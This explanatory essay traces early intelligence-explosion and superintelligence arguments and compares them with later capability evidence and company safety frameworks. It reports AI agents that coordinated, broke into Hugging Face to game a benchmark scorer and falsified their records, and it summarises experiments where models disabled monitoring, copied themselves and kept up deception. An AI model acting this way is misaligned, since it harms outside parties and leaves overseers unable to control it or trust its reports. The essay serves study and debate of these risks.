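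Yudkowsky's main evidence for an intelligence explosion came from human evolution. Our ancestors' minds kept improving without needing exponentially longer stretches of natural selection, which would be surprising if every gain were much harder than the last. When he announced the report, he suggested that the growth of hominid brains showed extra brain tissue becoming more worthwhile, presumably because its wiring had improved. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to make their neurons faster, as an AI could. In a footnote, he called his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". He did not think anybody understood intelligence well enough to make a calculation like Fermi's, and he presented the speed of growth as an open problem.

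Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI, and some of their reasons did not depend on a machine redesigning itself. People can copy a program, run it on faster hardware and let the copies share what they learn. A thousand copies of a program as capable as a competent engineer might outdo any human team, even if no copy was cleverer than the original. This is probably the best argument that AI would not stay at the human level for long.

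### Hanson's objection

Hanson had argued against a sudden, local takeoff several years earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky debated it in late 2008 ("foom" is the imagined sound of a hard takeoff). By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought that machine labour could double the world economy in somewhere between a month and a year. He doubted that one small project could produce that growth alone.

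He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that is looking for investors. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Hanson thought something like this had already been tried. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team astonished a thousand professionals by demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped them much, because good tools need "thousands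 of small insights" that accumulate among many builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete, because a computer mouse did not improve the brains of the people who designed mice. An AI that improved its own thinking would use that better thinking to make the next improvement. He considered the evolution of the human brain a closer precedent for this than any office technology.

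Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead. Two important ones were that success depended on a few crucial choices and that rivals could not easily learn from the leader. He thought that industry had spread more evenly than earlier advances because information leaked. After Hanson corrected his use of the word "friendly", Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added some of his own. Their main disagreement was therefore factual. If a few secret insights are enough for general intelligence, a small team might take over the world, but if it takes many ideas that everyone soon copies, the leader should never get very far in front.

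### Legg's forecast and the neural networks

Legg took the danger seriously but expected AGI to arrive in a less dramatic way. Alexander Kruel interviewed him for LessWrong in 2011, as part of a series of interviews about AI that ran until 2013 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. According to what he later told TIME, he already held the 2028 estimate before the interview.

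Legg considered "human level" a vague term because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. He thought engineers who understood the system would probably make the first large jump beyond human level by scaling it up. Self-improvement would likely follow, he thought, but it might be very fast or might prove impossible. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said nobody had a good estimate.

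When Kruel asked what would show that AGI was near, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and apply what it learned in one game to another. DeepMind later worked extensively on games, most famously with AlphaGo, but the systems that became broadly useful learned mainly from text.

Good had come closer to this in the 1960s, when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a huge artificial neural network that people would teach by reward and correction, much like a child. He expected it to handle ordinary language with ease, to translate, and perhaps to produce "fine prose and poetry at high speed". He was less accurate about the hardware, since he wanted many of the machine's parts to communicate by tiny radio transmitters.

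By 2008, neural networks were good at tasks such as reading handwritten digits, but most people who thought about AGI considered them a distant prospect at best. Yudkowsky's main objection, which has held up better than his expectations about timing, was that their builders could not see how the networks reached their answers. He thought nobody should trust a powerful machine built that way, though he did not say that neural networks could never work.

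In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, published in December 2023, Aaronson admitted that he had been wrong, but argued that Yudkowsky had not foreseen what happened either, because he seemed to expect somebody to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. The advances came from scaling, which means making a network larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Aaronson had an interest in sharing the blame, but his account fits a picture in which the first AI gets ahead by rewriting its own code.

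Aaronson also came close to anticipating large language models. In 2014 he thought that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet might make it vastly better. He wondered why the experts were not already trying this, and assumed they had a good reason.

### What came instead

Language models acquired separately some abilities that the early writers had expected to arrive together. In 2020 GPT-3 could write fluent English on almost any subject, but it made arithmetic mistakes that a child would catch. On Yudkowsky's scale of minds, fluent language was one of the last abilities an AI would acquire before quickly surpassing Einstein, but GPT-3 had it while remaining far below Einstein's level. This unevenness, which people now call jaggedness, counts against treating intelligence as one quantity, though abilities could still tend to rise together. Some people anticipated it. In a later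 questionnaire, quoted by Gyrodiot, Kruel asked about AI as good as humans or better, "perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

GPT-3 was also closer to Karnofsky's tool than to Omohundro's chess robot. Its breadth came from the range of human writing it was trained on, and it did nothing until somebody gave it text to continue. Karnofsky was right that a broad system could begin as a tool, but developers later turned such models into agents, as his critics predicted and much as Yudkowsky's paperclip recipe would suggest. Omohundro's argument may well apply to these agents, but people had a broad AI to study for several years before they had one that could work alone for long.

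Hanson seems to have been closer to right than Yudkowsky about whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest. Researchers at Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. Several companies have since stayed close to one another in capability. The result is more mixed on what intelligence is made of. Hanson put more faith in gathering a great deal of knowledge than in finding a clever general design. Language models use one fairly simple general design, but they also need a vast amount of knowledge.

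The advances Aaronson described in 2023 came from people making networks larger, not from a machine redesigning itself. Legg had given engineers a similar role, though he was talking about the step beyond human level.

Machines could also take over a good deal of AI research without speeding it up very much. If an AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.33 times as fast. On the same assumptions, the AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. These figures are rough, because a share of the work is not necessarily the same share of the time, and an AI might also help with the parts that people still do.

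AI also improves differently from what the idea of seed AI suggested. A language model's abilities lie in billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to rewrite them by hand to make the model smarter. An AI researcher can write better training code or run experiments, but the benefit mostly arrives with a later model, after more training and perhaps after somebody builds another data centre. This delay slows growth, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. AI research could therefore yield far more than is put into it and still take months or years to show results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes something of this kind, in which AI that speeds up research brings a century of technological progress in a few years. That would still be frightening, but it is much slower than the weeks or hours discussed in the original debate.

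Defenders of the early argument can reply that it has not yet been tested. Good was writing about a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, and nobody has built one. If takeoff begins only when AI can do the whole job of AI research, the years since GPT-3 came before it, and their slow pace is little evidence of how fast progress will be afterward. Yudkowsky could also point out that he never predicted smooth progress toward takeoff.

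This is a reasonable defence of the claim that an intelligence explosion could happen. It does not support the expectation that breadth and independent action would arrive in one machine, or that AGI would be dangerous almost as soon as it appeared, unless "AGI" means something considerably more capable than a system that can attempt most subjects. Many early writers did mean something more capable. Muehlhauser, for example, leaned towards defining AGI as a machine that could do nearly every job. By that standard, the dangerous period they expected may still be ahead.

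## The dangerous powers expected by 2014, and what later systems did

The early safety writers called AGI dangerous mainly because they thought a single system might outmanoeuvre everybody else, including governments and the people who had built it, and less because it might help a criminal rob a bank. Bostrom called such a system's position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for their owner "to achieve complete world domination".

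That is a very high bar. An AI that helped terrorists kill a million people would not meet it. Neither would an AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself, since it would not end up dominating the world. Bostrom set the bar there because he wanted to know who would control the long-term future, and he thought this depended on whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it.

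He judged how likely that was by looking at how long the Cold War superpowers took to match each other's achievements. The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb 49 months after the United States did. The gap was four months for satellites and one month for putting a person in space. The longest of the six gaps he listed was 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A takeoff of days or weeks would be over before a rival that far behind could respond.

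A slower takeoff could also produce a single winner if it sped up towards the end. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, with one project six months ahead of the next. The AI improves for nine months until it does most of the work of improving itself, then reaches superintelligence in the last three. When the leader finishes, the runner-up is six months in, still three months short of the point where progress speeds up.

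### Six superpowers

Bostrom listed six strategically important tasks and called great skill at any of them a superpower. He used tasks instead of an intelligence score because he thought a score would not show what such a system could do. Even if somebody proved that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, it might just be very good at IQ tests.

| Superpower | What the system does well | What it could gain |
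|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research | A more intelligent version of itself |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, even against clever opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over governments |
| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | Escape, stolen money and computing power, control of infrastructure |
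| Technology research | Designing and modelling new technologies | Weapons, surveillance, eventually space colonies |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Money for influence, services and hardware |

A system has a "superpower" here only if its ability in a skill substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. A program that broke into computers better than any human expert would not qualify if the world's security teams, using AI of their own, could together keep up with it. By this definition, no AI system had any of the six superpowers by late 2026. Researchers can still measure how far systems have progressed in each skill, and most of the evidence below comes from such measurements.

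Bostrom expected the powers to arrive close together, because an AI that was good enough at AI research could give itself the other five. In his takeover scenario, a seed AI soon does this, then prepares in secret while pretending to be docile, and acts openly once it is too strong to stop. He allowed for an AI with only some of the powers, such as a specialised engineering system that knew nothing about people. But he suspected that real technological research might need too many other abilities for a specialist to do it.

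The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence would bring this much power. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes his objection. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity took our ancestors from ordinary animals to masters of the planet. Davis replied that a much larger earlier increase had no such effect. He argued that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no great advantage, rather than as a human is to a mouse.

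One commenter on the post made the related point that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as we are but could do very little of what we can, because they lacked the culture accumulated since. This seems right about humans, but it is less reassuring about AI than it was in 2014, because a language model now gets much of the written part of that culture in training.

### The AI-box games

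Some people thought the obvious precaution was to keep a powerful AI in a "box", a sealed computer with only a text link to its operators. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would persuade an operator to let it out. People kept telling him that nothing an AI typed could make them release it, so in 2002 he offered to play the AI in a private online chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper refused to release him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

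The first two games had no rules beyond the minimum time and a promise of secrecy. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a full set, which he said he had followed voluntarily:

- The AI player may lie and may use any argument, but cannot bribe or threaten the real person at the other end.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking somebody into typing the right words does not count.
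- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or for none, but has to keep talking.
- If the gatekeeper demands, say, a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that here it is, and both then treat the cure as real.
- Neither player ever reveals what they said, only who won, unless both agree.

Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out in March 2002, and David McFadzean did the same that July, with $20 at stake. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) described three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He won the first and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

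There are no public transcripts because Yudkowsky expected anyone who read the winning argument to say that it would not have worked on them. He was probably right, but the secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether his arguments would work outside a game. Both players knew that there was no real AI and that agreeing to release it would harm nobody. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One gatekeeper who released him later wrote that he had not cared about the money when he started, and that he still favoured boxing AIs where it made sense.

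Other people's games were inconclusive. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. To find out whether this was skill or luck, Tuxedage then played the AI against the two highest bidders and lost both games, one of them after two and a half hours and about 13,000 words.

The games do support the modest conclusion that some people who are sure they will refuse end up agreeing. This could matter a great deal if an AI can keep trying. An AI with a 1% chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts would get out about 63% of the time. Operators could limit the number of attempts or require several people to agree to release it.

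AI companies connected their models to the internet without anyone having to persuade them. They did so because customers wanted to use the models, and later turned the models into agents for the same reason.

### The nanotechnology scenario

A second illustration, which Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, addressed the objection that a program without a body could not do much harm. In it, an AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, orders the matching DNA by email from commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks someone to get them to mix what arrives. The mixture forms very simple molecular machines that follow instructions, and the AI uses them to build better ones. This would give it the kind of molecular manufacturing that Gubrud worried about in 1997, without the backing of a government or an army.

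Bostrom thought the protein design required superhuman intelligence, but most of the scheme needed only human intelligence. Swindlers find gullible helpers every day, he argued, and one helper would probably be enough. He also warned readers not to fixate on the details, which he included to show that some route might exist. So it would be unfair to treat the scenario as a forecast, but it is still useful for comparison because engineers have since built an AI that solved a large part of its hardest step.

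### Technology research

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. Biologists had worked on this problem for 50 years. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

The scenario also required an AI to design a protein sequence for a given job, and then to make many such proteins work together as a machine. But a narrow system, AlphaFold, solved much of the protein-folding problem, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had treated as work for a superintelligence. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation or send an email, and it does not plan how to use proteins. It shows that an AI can make a major scientific advance while lacking the other five powers, something Bostrom had considered possible but doubtful.

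The best recent evidence about broader systems comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include claimed results about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The model has worked in several branches of mathematics, whereas AlphaFold does one kind of prediction.

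Mathematicians have not yet had time to check most of the 722 papers. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so people mainly need to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. The others lack Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. The papers are therefore best treated as claims of very different reliability, and their number is a poor measure of how much new mathematics they contain.

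Even if nearly all the manuscripts turn out to be correct, they are in mathematics, a subject that suits AI because a program can test a proof in seconds. Somebody has to build a new weapon or a molecular machine to find out whether it works. The power Bostrom called technology research included designing things that work in the physical world, and neither AlphaFold nor the manuscripts come close to the arsenal he had in mind.

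### Hacking

Bostrom expected an AI to use hacking to escape confinement and to steal money and computing power. By 2026, systems had moved from answering questions about hacking to doing it, more clearly than with any of his other five powers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measures this skill partly on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent can attack without hurting anyone. One range takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

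This is impressive because the chain is so long. If an agent had one try at each step and succeeded 95% of the time, it would finish all 32 steps in only about 19% of attempts. To finish in 30% of attempts, it would need to succeed about 96% of the time at each step. Real agents can retry, so these figures don't estimate the model's reliability, but they show how small errors add up over a long attack. However, the designers of a range know there is a way through, while an attacker can't be sure of that at a real company, where staff may also notice the attack and shut it down.

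Three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. OpenAI was using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

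METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to flaws in the test. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

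This goes well beyond the cyber range, because the target was real and nobody had asked for the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, the company did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face had announced a breach.

But the 700 agents, which were trying to pass a broken test, fell far short of Bostrom's hacking superpower. They did not overcome the world's combined defences or keep their attack secret. According to METR, the activity died down as many of the agents' runs ended, and the investigators found no plan to continue afterwards.

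The three researchers who investigated the incident had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that took part in the incident, for some of this work. According to Platformer, the researchers said they had not caught it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have.

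### Manipulation

Early writers on social manipulation mostly imagined one extraordinarily persuasive machine talking a human gatekeeper into releasing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on more ordinary persuasion. They involved nearly 7,000 people and about 19,000 conversations, and provide far better evidence than the AI-box games did.

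In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat. They gave the human persuaders incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000, and let the debaters choose the topics.

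| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not clearly improve their results. Across the first two experiments, none of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human belonged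 to.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 (another Anthropic model) or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the harmless chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters because it wrote faster and at greater length, a less sinister explanation than early readers of the AI-box games might have guessed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion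 well whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were bad at noticing which ones were false.

So the systems were better than experts because they could produce more material, not because they had found a secret weakness in the human mind. This is still an advantage, since nobody outside an experiment will slow down an AI's typing. Thousands of copies can also talk to different people at once.

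Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

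The study is a poor guide to whether an AI could persuade a gatekeeper. Its participants had volunteered for paid surveys and had no strong reason to resist. Moving someone's view several points on a policy question is much easier than getting a trained guard to do something they have promised not to do. But persuasion far weaker than mind control can still be politically useful. A company using an AI to get a law changed, or an AI pursuing that goal itself, could gain a lot by slightly shifting many people's views just before a vote.

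### Strategizing

The strategic AI Bostrom described would hide its abilities and pretend to cooperate until it was strong enough to act. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, tested parts of this by giving models a goal and then letting them discover that their overseers wanted something else. Several models tried to switch off what they took to be monitoring, or to copy themselves elsewhere. OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. The researchers had designed these situations to make scheming useful, so the results show that the models could scheme but don't measure how often they would in ordinary work.

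A system can only behave well during tests and badly afterwards if it can tell tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), mixed test conversations with ones from real use and asked models to say which were which. For a random pair with one conversation of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse at this.

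The July agents gave a less artificial demonstration of how far strategizing had come and how badly it could still go wrong. One agent took charge of much of the effort. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the agents' message board, and other agents passed the work it assigned further down. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the group would learn from. Together, the agents reached goals that none could have reached alone.

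They also tried to falsify the records of what they were doing. The investigators found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of it on a small scale.

Yet most of this work was unnecessary. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had a way to produce answers that the benchmark would accept. They kept going for days, and attacked an outside company, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts too and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

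A good strategist would have tested that assumption first. The agents could organise hundreds of workers but could not work out what they were facing, and Bostrom's scenario requires both abilities. It also requires sustaining a plan for months, while these agents pursued a short-term goal for a few days.

### Self-improvement and money

Bostrom's scenario starts with intelligence amplification. In practice, AI systems became useful in the other areas while people were still directing AI research, although AI was doing a growing share of that research.

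Economic productivity has also worked out differently from his scenario, since the money that AI earns belongs to companies and their customers. An AI that made money for itself would still depend on people's cooperation. When readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed a program that might win a large share of the world's wealth by trading, one answered that governments would close the stock markets first. That reader may have been too optimistic about governments, but money is only useful to an AI while people agree to accept it, and they could stop.

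### What if one system has them all?

The early writers expected one machine to acquire the dangerous powers together and use them for its own ends, but the powers came separately, years apart. AlphaFold made its advance in 2020, when language models could barely do arithmetic. AI systems that outargued champion debaters and completed a 32-step attack came about six years later. For most of that time, people chose what the systems worked on and could turn them off. Rival companies also had models of similar ability, which makes it harder for any one system to exceed the rest of the world combined.

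Defenders of the early view reasonably reply that they were worried about a system that could plan, hack, deceive and persuade at the same time, not about a persuasive chatbot or a protein predictor. Each ability makes up for gaps in the others. An AI that cannot break through a security system might persuade an employee to open it, and one that can falsify its records has more time to do either. On this view, experience with systems that had only some of these abilities is weak evidence about what happens when one system has them all.

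The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence for this reply so far, because it combined hacking, planning and concealment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in *Planned Obsolescence* that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes her as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", on a path where the agents would first take over the AI company. This was her personal opinion, and nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. But she had spent days studying what the agents did, and she found both their motives and their achievements worse than she had expected.

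Her route also requires much less than Bostrom's six superpowers. Agents inside an AI company would only have to get past that company's own controls and go unnoticed long enough to use its computers, rather than outmatch the whole world at hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked somebody else. Nobody knows whether it would sooner notice agents that had a longer plan and were trying to hide.

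## Dangerous capability as a set of thresholds

Bostrom's six superpowers could not help a company decide whether to release a particular model, because by the time a model had one, it would be too late. OpenAI faced a release decision with lower stakes in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest version.

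OpenAI released the remaining versions of GPT-2 in stages over nine months, while its staff and outside partners studied the possible harms. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, reports that they had found "minimal evidence of misuse" when the company decided to publish the two largest versions. Researchers argued about the staged release, though *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some still recommend the tactic.

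The caution looks excessive now. But OpenAI had asked what people could do with one particular model that they couldn't do before, and it could investigate this without deciding how intelligent the model was. But it had no fixed level of danger at which it would have kept the largest version private.

### Nine capabilities to look for

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, turned this kind of worry into a programme of tests. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By an extreme risk they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states. They wanted developers to find out whether a model could cause such harm and, separately, whether it would tend to. Dangerous capabilities concern only whether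 it could. They listed nine:

- cyber-offence: finding flaws in computer systems, exploiting them and avoiding detection;
- deception: telling believable lies and keeping track of what to hide;
- persuasion and manipulation: changing what people believe, or getting them to do things they otherwise would not;
- political strategy: planning how to gain and use influence among many competing actors;
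- weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones;
- long-horizon planning: carrying out plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong;
- AI development: building new AI systems or making existing ones more dangerous;
- situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and telling tests from real use;
- self-proliferation: escaping, earning money and running other AI systems with it.

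Much of this overlaps with Bostrom's list, but the bar is far lower because a model doesn't have to outmatch the rest of the world. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misused it or it had the wrong aims. A well-behaved model on a secure computer can therefore have a dangerous capability without ever hurting anyone.

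They left out harm caused by incompetence, so a chatbot that gave millions of people bad medical advice would not count, however many it hurt. They also left out harms that depend mainly on how society reacts to AI, because testing a model reveals little about them.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Companies put the idea into practice with capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve companies' policies and found that eight included conditions for halting development. The method has five steps, and biological weapons are a good example of how they work.

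1. Name a harm. A small group releases a pathogen that kills a very large number of people.
2. Describe how a model could contribute. Few people who might want to do this have the skill, so a model that taught them could remove the main obstacle. Safety researchers call such a description a threat model.
3. Set a level. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the level is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
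4. Test for it. Staff might give the model difficult laboratory questions, or watch what beginners achieve with its help.
5. Apply safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. It also tries to stop thieves from copying the model.

Testing is probably the hardest step, because the level describes what a person could do with the model, while a virology exam only measures what the model knows.

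### Uplift, and a trial with beginners

Uplift is how much a system improves what a person can do, compared with the tools they already had. The baseline has to stay fixed. If a company compared each new model only with the previous one, every release might look like a small step even after the total uplift had become very large. OpenAI therefore compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

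The most direct way to measure uplift is to let some people use AI, withhold it from others and see who succeeds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of this kind, conducted in the summer of 2025 with 153 beginners. One group could use language models, and the other had only ordinary internet access. The two groups averaged 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 on a scale of laboratory experience. Both attempted tasks, such as growing cells, that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

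Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but chance could still explain it.

A trial this small could easily miss a useful effect. By a standard calculation, AI would have had to raise completion from 6.6% to about 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The models also date from mid-2025, and the participants may have been less skilled than the science graduates in Anthropic's threshold. Terrorists could also spend more than one summer on the work. The result is decent evidence that those models did not make beginners as capable as virologists, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

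Beginners gained much more when they worked only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times what it was without the models. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The models did not help on long written virology questions, where the group without them scored slightly higher.

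The two results are consistent if beginners lack practical skill as well as knowledge. In that case, a company that tests only knowledge will tend to apply safeguards before its model can make a beginner dangerous. That is an acceptable mistake if the alternative is to apply them afterwards.

### Three companies, three sets of lines

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The table paraphrases the main thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and recent versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

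| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: significant help to people with basic training. Novel weapons: a substitute for scarce, world-leading experts | High: real help for novices making known threats. Critical: lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add severe harm; also covers radiological and nuclear weapons |
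| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes obstacles to attacks on a large scale. Critical: breaks into many well-defended systems by itself | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equals a good mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automates the research | Substantially speeds up AI research, or automates it |
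| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold since 2025 | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Sabotage by the AI itself | Could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | A subject for research, with no threshold | Assessed together with AI research |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

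The most surprising gap is Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold, since its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack. The company can still take precautions against a risk for which it has set no threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei, defending the company, cited the delay of Mythos as one of its costly precautions. But a reader who learns that a model has crossed no thresholds needs to know which company set them, because two companies could give different answers about the same model.

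### What they added, dropped and loosened

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. A model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

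Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from testing for it. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support both sides a little. AI out-argued elite debaters, which makes persuasion worth tracking, but the effect mostly faded within months and was far below OpenAI's old Critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding harmful manipulation that September.

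The same revision loosened OpenAI's rules on release. According to Fortune, the company had promised to release nothing above "medium" risk. It would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and might release a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure and the new attention to models used inside the company, but criticized the document as a weak commitment because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

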